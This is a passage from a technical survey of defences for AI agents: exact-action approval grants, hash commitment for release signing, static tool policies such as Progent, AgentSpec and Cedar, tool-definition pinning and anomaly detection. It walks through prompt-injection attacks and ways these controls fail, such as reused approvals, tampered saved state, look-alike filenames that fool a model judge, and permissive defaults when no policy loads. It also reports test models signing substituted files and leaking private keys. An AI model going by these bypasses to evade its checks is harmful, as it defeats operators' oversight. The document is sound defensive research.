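An approval shouldn't replace a permission either. In a demonstration from *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), a person approves a step, but the runtime still refuses it because the agent lacks permission to write the file. A parent agent's permissions don't make up for the missing one. Once agents can start subagents, an agent could otherwise get around its own limits by launching a copy with more permissions. *L3M* includes a theorem that a subagent's permissions at launch never exceed its parent's and that no agent grants itself anything. It doesn't prove that the permission tokens can't be forged, and relies on the build process for that.

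*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a stricter check for delegated work. The monitor allows an action only if the right agent holds the grant, the grant covers the action's purpose, operation, data and destination, and every grant further up the chain is still active.

Some agents will legitimately need permissions they did not start with. *ToolFence* (2026) passes an agent's request for a new capability to a separate model, which sees only the user's request and a description of the capability. For a payment, that description can require that the user supplied the recipient without including the proposed account number, so an attacker's account number never reaches the separate model. The agent no longer widens its own permissions, but a model still decides whether to widen them.

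### Grants for one exact request

A system can run a different action from the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvals that named only a run or a session. Attackers who changed the arguments afterwards, reused an old approval or applied it to a new recipient succeeded every time. Once the approval covered the exact action, changing the arguments and reusing an old approval always failed. In some designs, attempts to change the recipient then reached the simulated approver as new requests, and the approver missed the change 20% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues admit it is close to a matter of logic that approval for one action cannot authorise another, but the point matters because common software gets this wrong.

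Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could test in eight approval mechanisms whether the approved arguments stayed fixed. Three kept them fixed, and one did so unless the attacker could write to its session store. The other four let the arguments change. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, so anyone who can alter that state can replace a payment's recipient and send only "approve". An earlier report described the problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest release they measured. In five mechanisms, rolling back the saved state let a single approval run an action twice.

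In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a tighter form of approval, an execution grant that permits one fully specified action. A transfer, for example, must have its amount and recipient filled in before anyone rules on it, and changing either makes it a new request. The service checks the request against a root policy and an operational policy, which can add to the root policy's restrictions but not remove any. It refuses the request if any required evidence is missing, invalid, expired or conflicting.

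If everything passes, the service can issue a grant tied to that request. The agent must then redeem the grant. When it does, the service checks the current conditions again, because a policy may have changed or evidence may have expired in the meantime. A successful redemption uses up the grant. The operator can also revoke it, and it expires if unused.

Redeeming a grant is the difficult step, because two copies of an agent might present the same grant at once. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, ran 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts each, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. Their prototype covers one kind of financial transfer and keeps its grants in one program's memory, so a bank with many servers would need a shared database that provides the same guarantee. They also acknowledge that the grant offers no protection if the agent can reach the payment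 system by another route.

Approving every request is tiresome, so users want an "allow similar" button. Kodathala and colleagues provide one in their gateway, a program that checks and carries out the agent's requests. The permission it grants fixes the recipient, account and file path, and lets only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text vary. It also has an expiry time, a total cap and a limit on uses. In their simulations, the button cut the success rate of attempts to redirect an action from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because one thoughtless approval also covered later uses. Both approvers are computer models with assumed error rates, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact figures.

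The same audit found no runtime that keeps a signed record of approvals that outsiders can check. The frameworks store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's state. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the user's passkey signs a hash of the action, and anyone with the public key can later verify which action that device approved. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps only an ordinary log, which would not reveal tampering.

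### Payload commitment in two releases

All these approvals come after the agent has decided what to request. With payload commitment, the operator approves the content before the agent reads any untrusted material, by registering a hash of exactly what the service may sign. This is not possible if the agent writes the patch after reading that material.

In the first case, the maintainer has already reviewed a patch for the Windows bug and wants it released as version 2.4.1.

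1. A build machine that the agent cannot reach applies the patch, builds the package and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The operator's program registers the hash with the signing service.
3. The agent starts, reads the issues and falls for the injected one. It downloads the attacker's archive and copies it over the real package.
4. The agent calls `sign_release`. The service hashes the file, finds that it doesn't match and refuses in under a millisecond, without consulting a model.

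The archive has the right name and folder, but a hash comparison depends on neither. The attacker can still block the release, and the service will sign a bad patch if the maintainer approved it.

The maintainer reviews source code, but users install a built package, and two builds of the same source often differ in details such as timestamps. The agent must therefore sign the package the build machine produced, or the project needs builds that are identical every time. Sambrook and Sovio's example, a Git commit, avoids this problem because their tool leaves out the timestamp and the parent commit, so the operator can compute the hash in advance.

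Their service holds one hash at a time, and each new registration replaces the last. A project with separate Windows, Mac and Linux packages would have to register and sign them in turn. A list would be more convenient, but a leftover entry could let the agent sign an old file in place of the current one.

Once the agent has used `fetch_url`, the service also sends any signing request to a person, even if the hash matches. The release agent reads its issues with `fetch_url`, so its maintainers would have to confirm every release. This confirmation adds little when the hash matches, and a project might reasonably switch it off. The mark set by `fetch_url` doesn't carry over to text that the agent saves to disk and reads back. Sambrook and Sovio's agent has no tool for writing files, but the release agent can write them through `run_tests`.

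In the second case, the maintainer asks the agent to find the bug, fix it and release the result. Nobody can register a hash, because the patch doesn't exist yet. The fixed checks confirm that the agent may sign and has quota left. The judge then receives the maintainer's request, the tool, the key, the file's name and size, and the start of its hash, none of which shows what the code does. Even if the judge approves, the service holds the request for a person to review, because no hash is registered.

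That person has to read the patch, and a maintainer who reads it properly has already done the work the first case requires. The maintainer could then end the session, have the build machine package the reviewed patch, register the hash and start a second session that only signs and publishes. Either way, the release has to wait until someone reads the patch, but with two sessions the agent cannot change the patch after the review.

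### The signing experiments

Sambrook and Sovio published their tests of this stack in August 2026. They took the wording of their injections from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals. Three of the goals were to get the wrong file signed, and the fourth was to read out a private key. Three models each ran the 12 scenarios four times with the controls and four times without, for 144 trials in each condition.

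The test used models that follow injections and were told to obey all instructions, so that any protection would have to come from the controls. The combined result excludes a fourth model, which followed an injection in only one of 48 attempts.

Without the controls, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of trials. With all five layers and a registered hash, they succeeded in none of the 144 trials (95% confidence interval upper bound: 2.6%). In a second group of tests, the malicious instructions were in tool descriptions, where a compromised MCP server could put them.

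| Test | Success without controls | Success with the controls tested | What blocked the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected documents, hash registered | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 | Hash comparison, or no key file to read |
| Poisoned tools, hash registered | 17 of 27 | 0 of 27 | Hash comparison |
| Poisoned tools, no hash | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 | Requests to a person that timed out |
| Judge alone, substitute with an unrelated name | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 | The judge |
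| Judge alone, substitute with a plausible name | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 | Nothing |
| Judge alone, user names no file | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 | Nothing |

The zero in the first row is more reliable than most results in AI security, mainly because of the system's design. In 36 of the trials the protected system had no key file to steal, and in the other 108 a program compared two hashes. Repeating that comparison doesn't make it more reliable. The trials without controls are more informative because they show why the comparison is necessary. With the key isolated and every other check off, the models still signed the wrong file in 18 of 108 trials.

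The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed a substituted file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash revealed the key in 6 of 12 trials and signed a substituted file in only 1 of 24. An operator who tested a model against only one kind of attack could easily have concluded that it was safe.

For the poisoned tools, Sambrook and Sovio first used MCPTox, a public collection of tool-poisoning attacks. Its original attacks fooled the models in 37% to 48% of trials, but versions rewritten for signing tools worked in only 3% to 9%. Sambrook and Sovio therefore wrote three attacks themselves, which are the ones in the table.

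The models completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted, both with and without the controls. On the software emulator, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with the fixed checks alone and just over a second with the judge. When 20 agents signed at once, the average wait was 0.17 seconds without the judge and 23.6 seconds with it, because a single judge model handled the requests one by one. Sambrook and Sovio intend the design for rare, valuable signatures, where an extra second hardly matters.

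### What the judge could see

The judge's results depended almost entirely on the file's name. The user had asked for a signature on `contract.txt`. The judge blocked all 60 trials when the attacker substituted `appendix_b.txt`, but none when the substitute was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Because attackers can choose the filename, the judge's success in the first case offers no protection against one who picks a name resembling that of the requested file.

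The judge succeeded in another test partly because its instructions told it to reject names containing words such as "leak". Sambrook and Sovio had withheld the document's text and the agent's explanations from the judge so that nobody could argue with it. This closed one route for manipulation but left the judge with very little evidence.

They conclude that the judge is worth keeping only to spare people some obvious cases. No guarantee in their design depends on it, and an operator who prefers fixed rules can remove it.

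Kodathala and colleagues found that model judges refuse far more attacks when they can see the action itself. They gave 15 current models a set of attacks to approve or refuse, including an email to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an attacker. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that trusted code had generated from the actual tool call, including every recipient. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test files contained placeholder text.

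An approval card works for an email or a payment because the recipient and amount are most of what an approver needs to know. But a card that shows a software package's file name and hash doesn't reveal whether its code is dangerous.

### Requests that nobody answered

In the runs with poisoned tools that had no registered hash, the judge approved every signing call. The service then asked for human confirmation, and all 132 recorded blocks were timeouts that occurred because nobody replied.

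In the harmless inbox task, which also had no registered hash, the test program approved the request automatically, so the simulated reviewer refused every attack and accepted every legitimate request. Real reviewers will sometimes approve the wrong file, especially when requests pile up, and the prototype doesn't limit how many it sends them. The experiment shows that the system blocks requests when nobody is there to approve them, but it can't show how safe the system is with a busy maintainer because it doesn't measure wrong approvals.

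### Payments, mandates and session keys

Sambrook and Sovio suggest, without testing it, that commitment would also work for payments. The operator would fix the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice, and the payment service would refuse any transfer that differs, such as one to new bank details injected into the invoice. European rules already require something similar when people pay online. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the payer must see the amount and payee, the authentication code must be linked to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

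A user can easily approve an exact payment in advance for a monthly hosting bill of a known amount. If the agent has to learn the amount from the invoice, or find the product first, the user can only set limits.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate describes the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises payment for it. A closed mandate covers one finished checkout, while an open mandate records the user's limits before a cart exists.

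The agent drafts the mandates but needs the user's signature, which it gets through a Trusted Surface, the program that shows the mandate to the user. According to the vendor Eco, this is the only role in the protocol that an agent must not fill. An open mandate includes the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. Eco explains that once the agent has found a purchase within the limits, it signs the closed mandate with its own key and presents both documents. The parties that verify the payment check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one. AP2 requires this validation to run in deterministic code, even when the party doing it is an agent.

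Some cryptocurrency wallets apply the same idea through session keys. The owner authorises a temporary key that can sign only certain transactions, up to a spending limit and until a set time, and the wallet's code enforces those terms. In both arrangements the agent signs payments itself but cannot raise the limits the owner set. An agent compromised by prompt injection can still spend the whole allowance on the wrong thing from a permitted seller, so the limit should be a sum the owner can afford to lose.

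Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's sample implementation and found that its checks rejected every attempt to alter a payee, currency or amount, but they also found two weaknesses around those checks. First, the sample approval card displays a name the merchant chooses, while the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user. Second, the budget in an open mandate limits total spending only if the company running the system keeps a tally. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it. The researchers' own gateway tracks actions and spending across requests, and by default it requires a fresh approval once an agent reaches five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

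## Blocking unauthorised tools with static policies

A registered hash determines whether one signature is allowed, but an operator cannot register every file the agent will read or page it will fetch. The operator can still decide beforehand which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A static tool policy records those decisions as rules, and ordinary code checks every call against them without using a model.

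Static rules are useful because persuasive text doesn't affect how a program applies them. A bug report may convince the model that an archive on an unfamiliar site is the corrected release, but the harness still blocks every attempt to download it because the site isn't on its list of permitted hosts. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check tool calls because a program can reliably test a call's name and typed arguments, whereas the model reasons over free text. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, object to putting rules in the prompt because this relies on the same fallible model to interpret the task and enforce its own limits.

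People can also check a static rule before relying on it. A maintainer can read a ten-line policy and run last month's tool calls through it to see which ones it would have refused. Nobody can check in this way how a model will judge an issue that hasn't been written yet. But because a rule applies the same way every time, an attacker who finds a gap in it can exploit that gap repeatedly.

### One call through the check

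*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall for tool calls that illustrates most of what a policy check does. When the model requests a tool, this kind of check goes through six steps.

1. **Intercept the call.** The harness pauses before running anything and passes the tool's name and arguments to the checker. AEGIS does this by patching the libraries through which the agent's program talks to the model, so a developer only has to add two lines of code.
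2. **Normalise the arguments.** The checker rewrites them in one standard form. For example, it resolves `build/../downloads/lib.tar.gz` to `downloads/lib.tar.gz` and decodes characters that a web address can write in several ways. AEGIS also extracts text nested up to 32 levels deep in the arguments, and treats the call as suspicious if it has to stop before the end.
3. **Look up the agent and the tool.** The agent's identity has to come from the platform, outside the arguments that the model writes. Otherwise, as Millstone and colleagues warn, an agent could escape its own narrow policy by claiming to be another one.
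4. **Test the arguments** against the rules for that tool.
5. **Return an answer.** The checker allows the call, denies it or holds it for a person. In AEGIS, a hold suspends the whole agent for up to five minutes while the software checks every two seconds for a reply.
6. **Log the decision.** AEGIS signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain.

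Normalising is easy to overlook, but without it, a rule that accepts any path starting with `build/` would accept the first path in step 2, although the file is in the download folder. The tool also has to run the normalised call. If it receives the original text and interprets it differently, it opens a different file from the one the checker approved.

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a collection they had assembled from known techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries containing an ordinary "or" condition that resembled an injection attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Blocking all 48 attacks mainly shows that AEGIS recognises the kinds of attack its 22 search patterns describe, and Yuan and colleagues accept that it may miss new variants. It also cannot stop calls from the agent's code that bypass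 the patched libraries.

### Hiding a tool and refusing it

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to leave a tool out of the list that the harness sends to the model. This reduces accidental use, and a shorter list is easier for the model to choose from. But an injected instruction can name an unlisted tool, and the model can then write a call to it. If the harness still recognises the name, the call runs. Millstone and colleagues therefore require enforcement on the execution path of every tool that remains callable, whether or not it is listed.

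Hiding also works only on whole tools. The operator cannot hide `sign_release` because the release agent needs it, and the danger depends on which file the agent signs. Shi and colleagues compared their system's argument-level rules with a defence that uses a model to choose which tools a task requires and removes the rest. They found that this defence blocked more useful work and let more attacks through, because it had to either block a tool entirely or permit every use of it.

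### Allowlists, denylists and the default

A denylist blocks only the actions it lists, while an allowlist permits only the actions it lists. Thakker told Help Net Security that a few hard denials are a reasonable start for a new team. For any agent with a terminal, he said he would write an allowlist, because a coding agent will always find a command nobody thought to forbid. His policy permits the project's build, test, lint and format tools, read-only Git commands and file edits inside the repository. The agent has to ask before running anything else.

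A policy can combine allow and deny rules, for example by letting the agent read the whole repository except for a few files. The default determines how the harness handles a call that matches no rule, and it matters most when something changes. Suppose an MCP server adds a tool called `upload_package` overnight. The agent can use it the next morning under default allow, but under default deny it can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule allowing it.

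Default deny stops legitimate work whenever the policy omits something it should allow. Thakker's version reduces this problem by asking a person instead of refusing, though every question takes somebody's time. He also wants some limits enforced outside the command policy, with branch protection in the version control system and network rules in the firewall, so that they still hold if the agent gets around that policy.

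### A policy for the release agent

The operator of the release agent could write the following policy before work on version 2.4.1 starts.

```
agent:    release-agent
default:  deny

forbid  read_repo     if the file is named ".env" or ends in ".pem"
allow   read_repo     if the path is inside /project
allow   run_tests     if the suite is "unit" or "full"
allow   fetch_url     if the host is exactly code.example.org
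allow   sign_release  if the path is /project/build/lib-2.4.1.tar.gz
hold    sign_release  if the path is inside /project/build
```

The checker tries the forbid rule first, then the allow rules, then the hold rule. If nothing matches, it denies the call.

| Call | What the checker finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `read_repo("/project/src/parser.c")` | The path is inside the project | Allow |
| `read_repo("/project/.env")` | The tool is permitted, but the forbid rule names this file | Deny |
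| `fetch_url("https://code.example.org.fixes.net/lib.tar.gz")` | The host only begins like the permitted one | Deny |
| `sign_release("/project/build/../downloads/lib-2.4.1.tar.gz")` | The normalised path is in the download folder | Deny |
| `sign_release("/project/build/lib-2.4.1-windows.zip")` | The folder is right, but the file isn't the expected one | Hold |
| `upload_package("lib-2.4.1.tar.gz")` | No rule mentions the tool | Deny |

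The third call would have got through if the operator had written "the host starts with code.example.org". Small differences in wording like this decide whether a policy works, so it is worth testing the policy on awkward calls as well as ordinary ones.

The policy still cannot stop an attacker's archive that replaces the real package at the permitted path, so the operator also needs the registered hash. It also doesn't require a successful test run before signing, since that would need a rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions.

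### Progent: rules over tool names and arguments

Progent is a policy system for AI agents, built by researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and sets a fallback for refused calls. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern. The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. By default, Progent returns a message that gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can continue by other means.

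Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool, starting with the forbid rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also permitting the tools that read emails, look up the account and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

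One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent follows the instruction and tries to call `send_email`. Progent blocks the call because no rule permits that tool, and the agent goes back to posting its summary.

Policy updates are a weak point because the model that writes them reads the same poisoned emails. Shi and colleagues address this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. The solver searches for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. When the update limits Slack posts to one account, no such call exists, and Progent applies the change automatically. When the update adds `send_email`,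 the solver finds one, and Progent asks for approval, so the agent's permissions cannot expand unless somebody agrees.

An operator can also write fixed rules that take priority over the ones the model drafts. If a fixed rule forbids a call, no later update can permit it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data that tools return during banking, Slack, travel booking and office tasks. They also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted as the agent and wrote the policies.

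| Benchmark | Policy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Model-written at the start, then fixed | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Model-written and updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Model-written and updated, with human review | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Model-written | 3.9% |
| ASB | Hand-written | 0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for static policies in the strict sense. GPT-4o wrote those rules from the user's request before the agent read anything untrusted, and they stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without any updates. In the test that produced the 1.0% result, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver could not have blocked anything. That result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The guarantee that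 permissions only shrink depends on somebody refusing the bad expansions. Only 6% of updates in these tests needed approval, so users would face few questions.

Shi and colleagues report that task completion fell at most marginally on both benchmarks across the agent models they tried. Progent also helped stronger models, cutting the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. Three kinds of adaptive attack, including injected text that told the policy writer to permit more tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

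Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because booking the wrong hotel uses the same permission as booking the right one. Signing the wrong file likewise uses the same permission as signing the right one. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent's hand-written rules did better there because a person knew which tools to trust.

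*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for checking only tool calls, which does not stop attacks on the agent's written answers. It also warns that a poisoned tool result could lead the model to relax the rules. The solver protects well against this when a person reads the approval requests, but automatic approval by the operator removes that protection.

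### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate, enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, organise rules around dangerous events instead of permissions. A rule names a trigger, which can be a planned action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. It then lists predicates, which are small functions that return true or false, and says what to do if all of them are true. Their first example holds a bank transfer when the recipient isn't a family member. A similar rule for the release agent would look like this:

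```
rule @inspect_signature
trigger  sign_release
check    !is_in_build_directory
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

An AgentSpec rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the model re-examine its plan. Only some of these responses make the outcome independent of the model. When a rule has the model re-examine its plan, the rule's response is fixed, but the model's output still determines what happens next.

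A call that triggers no rule goes ahead, so AgentSpec works like a denylist. The rule above would hold a request to sign a file outside the build directory, but `upload_package` would run because no rule mentions it. This makes AgentSpec easier than Progent to add to an existing agent, but riskier when the agent gains a tool.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, which covers 25 kinds of danger with 30 cases each. They report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code. By their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, with a total of 58 attempts, the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged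 programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets through things like timing.

The second setting was a household robot whose dangerous tasks included pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third setting, an autonomous driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously violated it.

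People wrote the rules in these tests from descriptions of the dangers in the same collections. Wang and colleagues developed the rules without using most of the cases, so the tests included new examples, but only of known dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of risky code and 70.96% of hazards in the robot tests. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, including watering a plant, and others recognised only the sensitive files in o1's examples.

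Speed was not a problem. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds.

Other researchers have since tested AgentSpec in a setting that doesn't suit it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses it as a baseline on recorded agent runs, with three rules against destructive deletion, uploads and access to system files. The failures the paper studies include agents gradually changing their role or rewriting their goal. Such rules barely cover these failures, so the comparison tests the choice of rules more than AgentSpec's mechanism.

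### General policy engines

An operator can use a general policy engine instead of a language designed for agents. Companies already use these engines to decide what each employee and program may do. Wu and colleagues describe two of them, Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar. OPA evaluates structured data about a request against rules written in a language called Rego. It can run inside an application or as a separate service, so one set of rules can cover several systems. Cedar describes every request by its principal (who asks), action, resource and context. Its policies either permit or forbid requests, and it denies any request that no policy permits.

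For the release agent, the principal is the agent's identity, the action is signing, the resource is the package, and the context might include the time of day. Cedar can check policies against a schema, a declaration of which agents, actions and resources exist and what properties they have. According to Millstone and colleagues, a separate analysis tool can find rules that conflict, have no effect or deny everything. This is an advantage over reading a long policy by eye, but the tool cannot check whether the rules match what the company wanted.

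Neither engine interprets an agent's tool calls. Someone has to translate `update_issue` and its arguments into an action on a particular record, and no rule can test a field that the translation leaves out. The engine also only returns a decision, which the application has to enforce.

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a translation layer and a proxy around Cedar. The proxy runs outside the agent and holds the credentials for the services behind it. The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and an agent's builder can tighten those limits but not loosen them. Besides allowing or refusing a call, the proxy can shorten a query before it reaches the database, or remove confidential fields from the reply before the model reads it. For example, an agent can summarise an issue without seeing a password that someone pasted into the description.

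The test used agents on four models with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. All the agents had written instructions to respect the limits, and some also had the proxy. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, the answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials, the failure rate was 57.6% with instructions alone and 0.2% with the proxy.

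With this protection, the share of requests the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, a much larger drop than Wang and colleagues found with their robot. However, the share of allowed work that agents completed without a leak or forbidden change rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 9.5 to 35.2). Both figures are useful to a buyer, since staff will notice failed requests sooner than they notice that leaks have been prevented.

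The proxy didn't prevent every disclosure. In four answers, the agent worked out an exact protected value it had never received, and in another trial it inferred hidden information from the number of rows returned. Redpanda sells a production version of this design, but the tests cover only a simplified prototype with simulated services.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages that Microsoft released as open-source software in April 2026. The central package checks each action before it runs, using rules written in Rego, Cedar or a simple text format. Others handle agents' identities, plugin signatures and an emergency stop. The toolkit uses the extension points of common agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

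In the launch post, Microsoft claims that the toolkit addresses all ten of the main risks for agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The toolkit relies on a classifier of the agent's intent to address goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. But Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect injected instructions that corrupt the agent's reasoning, and that it judges each action separately.

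That document also shows that the toolkit allows every action if a developer installs it but forgets to load any policy files, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". An outside red-team analysis by Periculo identified this risk. The toolkit does deny an action when the policy check itself fails with an error. It also has a strict mode that denies actions by default, which Microsoft recommends for production, but operators have to know about it to turn it on.

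A smaller inconsistency could have the same effect. The Python and .NET versions give agents identifiers that begin with `did:mesh`, while the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use `did:agentmesh`. A rule for one prefix doesn't match agents with the other, so a mismatched forbid rule never applies. Somebody will notice a mismatched allow rule in strict mode, because it stops legitimate work.

Microsoft advertises rule evaluation in under 0.1 milliseconds. That is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process, but Microsoft estimates 5 to 50 milliseconds for each exchange between agents on different machines. Even 50 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to reply.

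*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a competing design, raises the more serious objection that the toolkit's policy engine is a library inside the agent's own process, so code that takes over that process can change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. As with approval functions inside the agent's process, the danger is greatest if `run_tests` executes there too. Microsoft itself calls the toolkit application-layer middleware and recommends using containers and network policies alongside it. AgentKernel puts its checks in a separate program that controls the only routes to models, tools and storage.

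There is much less independent evidence about how many attacks the toolkit stops. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests, but these show that the code does what its developers intended. The violation rate that Microsoft measured for written safety instructions is evidence that agents need some control, but not that this toolkit works. Neither AgentKernel's criticism nor Periculo's analysis includes a measured attack success rate.

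### Pinning approved tool definitions

A policy refers to tools by name, but the tool behind a name can change. The weakness in the Cursor flaw (CVE-2025-54136) was approval by name, and an allow rule that identifies a tool only by a name such as `fetch_url` has the same weakness.

Pinning a tool's definition guards against changes made after approval. When the operator approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of its name, description and list of arguments, along with the command that starts the server if it runs locally. The harness recomputes the hash each time the agent connects and, if it differs, withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

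A change to a tool's description alone can cause harm. Suppose the server behind `fetch_url` adds an instruction to the description for the model to put the contents of its latest file in the web address. The policy still allows the call because the tool and host are both permitted. A change to the tool's arguments can also get past the policy. If the tool gains an option to send data as well as receive it, a rule that checks only the host will permit that too. Rules should therefore refuse unlisted arguments, for the same reason that the policy refuses unlisted tools.

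Microsoft's toolkit scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate well-known tools before the model reads them. Scanning can catch a tool that was malicious from the start, which pinning would leave in place. But a scanner can miss malicious text it doesn't recognise, while a hash comparison detects any change. The toolkit can also verify a plugin's signature, which proves who published it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a bad update, so a valid signature shouldn't replace the comparison with the approved version.

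Pinning creates review work because legitimate edits to a tool's description, even typo corrections, change the hash. An operator can reduce the number of reviews by installing a fixed version of a local server and updating it on a schedule, which also lets the harness pin the program file. For a server that someone else hosts, the harness can compare only the definition it receives, so the hash will still match if the owner changes the code but not the definition.

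## Detecting changes in an agent's behaviour

Some attacks consist entirely of calls that the policy allows. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has copied out the whole catalogue. None of the calls breaks a rule or returns an error, and only their number is unusual.

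A stolen token causes the same difficulty, because it works just as well on a thief's computer. An operator could write a rule against either abuse, such as a limit on calls per hour, but only after anticipating it. Behavioural anomaly detection doesn't require that foresight. It compares what an agent is doing with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what it normally does, and raises an alert when the two differ enough.

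Security teams have monitored employees in this way for years. Simon Hunt's *Bringing agents into the picture*, written for Securonix, which sells such monitoring, extends the argument to agents. An agent may have permission to use a document store, but if it suddenly retrieves far more than usual, or calls tools it rarely uses, its permissions don't explain the change. The approach works only if an attack changes something in the log that harmless work doesn't change just as often.

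### What the log has to contain

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a detector described below, collects its logs at a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. The gateway records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company running somebody else's agent may be unable to get. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, needs the agent's prompts and replies. These help explain an odd session, but keeping them gives the operator a second store of confidential text to protect.

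Each entry must also identify the agent and its task. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may have the network traffic from such a session but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

The simplest detectors reduce a session to a few numbers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists ten, including the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, immediate repeats, and the average length of the tools' replies. Two of them count calls to tools whose names contain words such as "send" or "delete", which suggest that the tool changes something. These words picked out only 44% of the tools that an AI annotator had marked as changing something, so a detector that relies on them can easily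 miss a dangerous tool whose name contains none of them.

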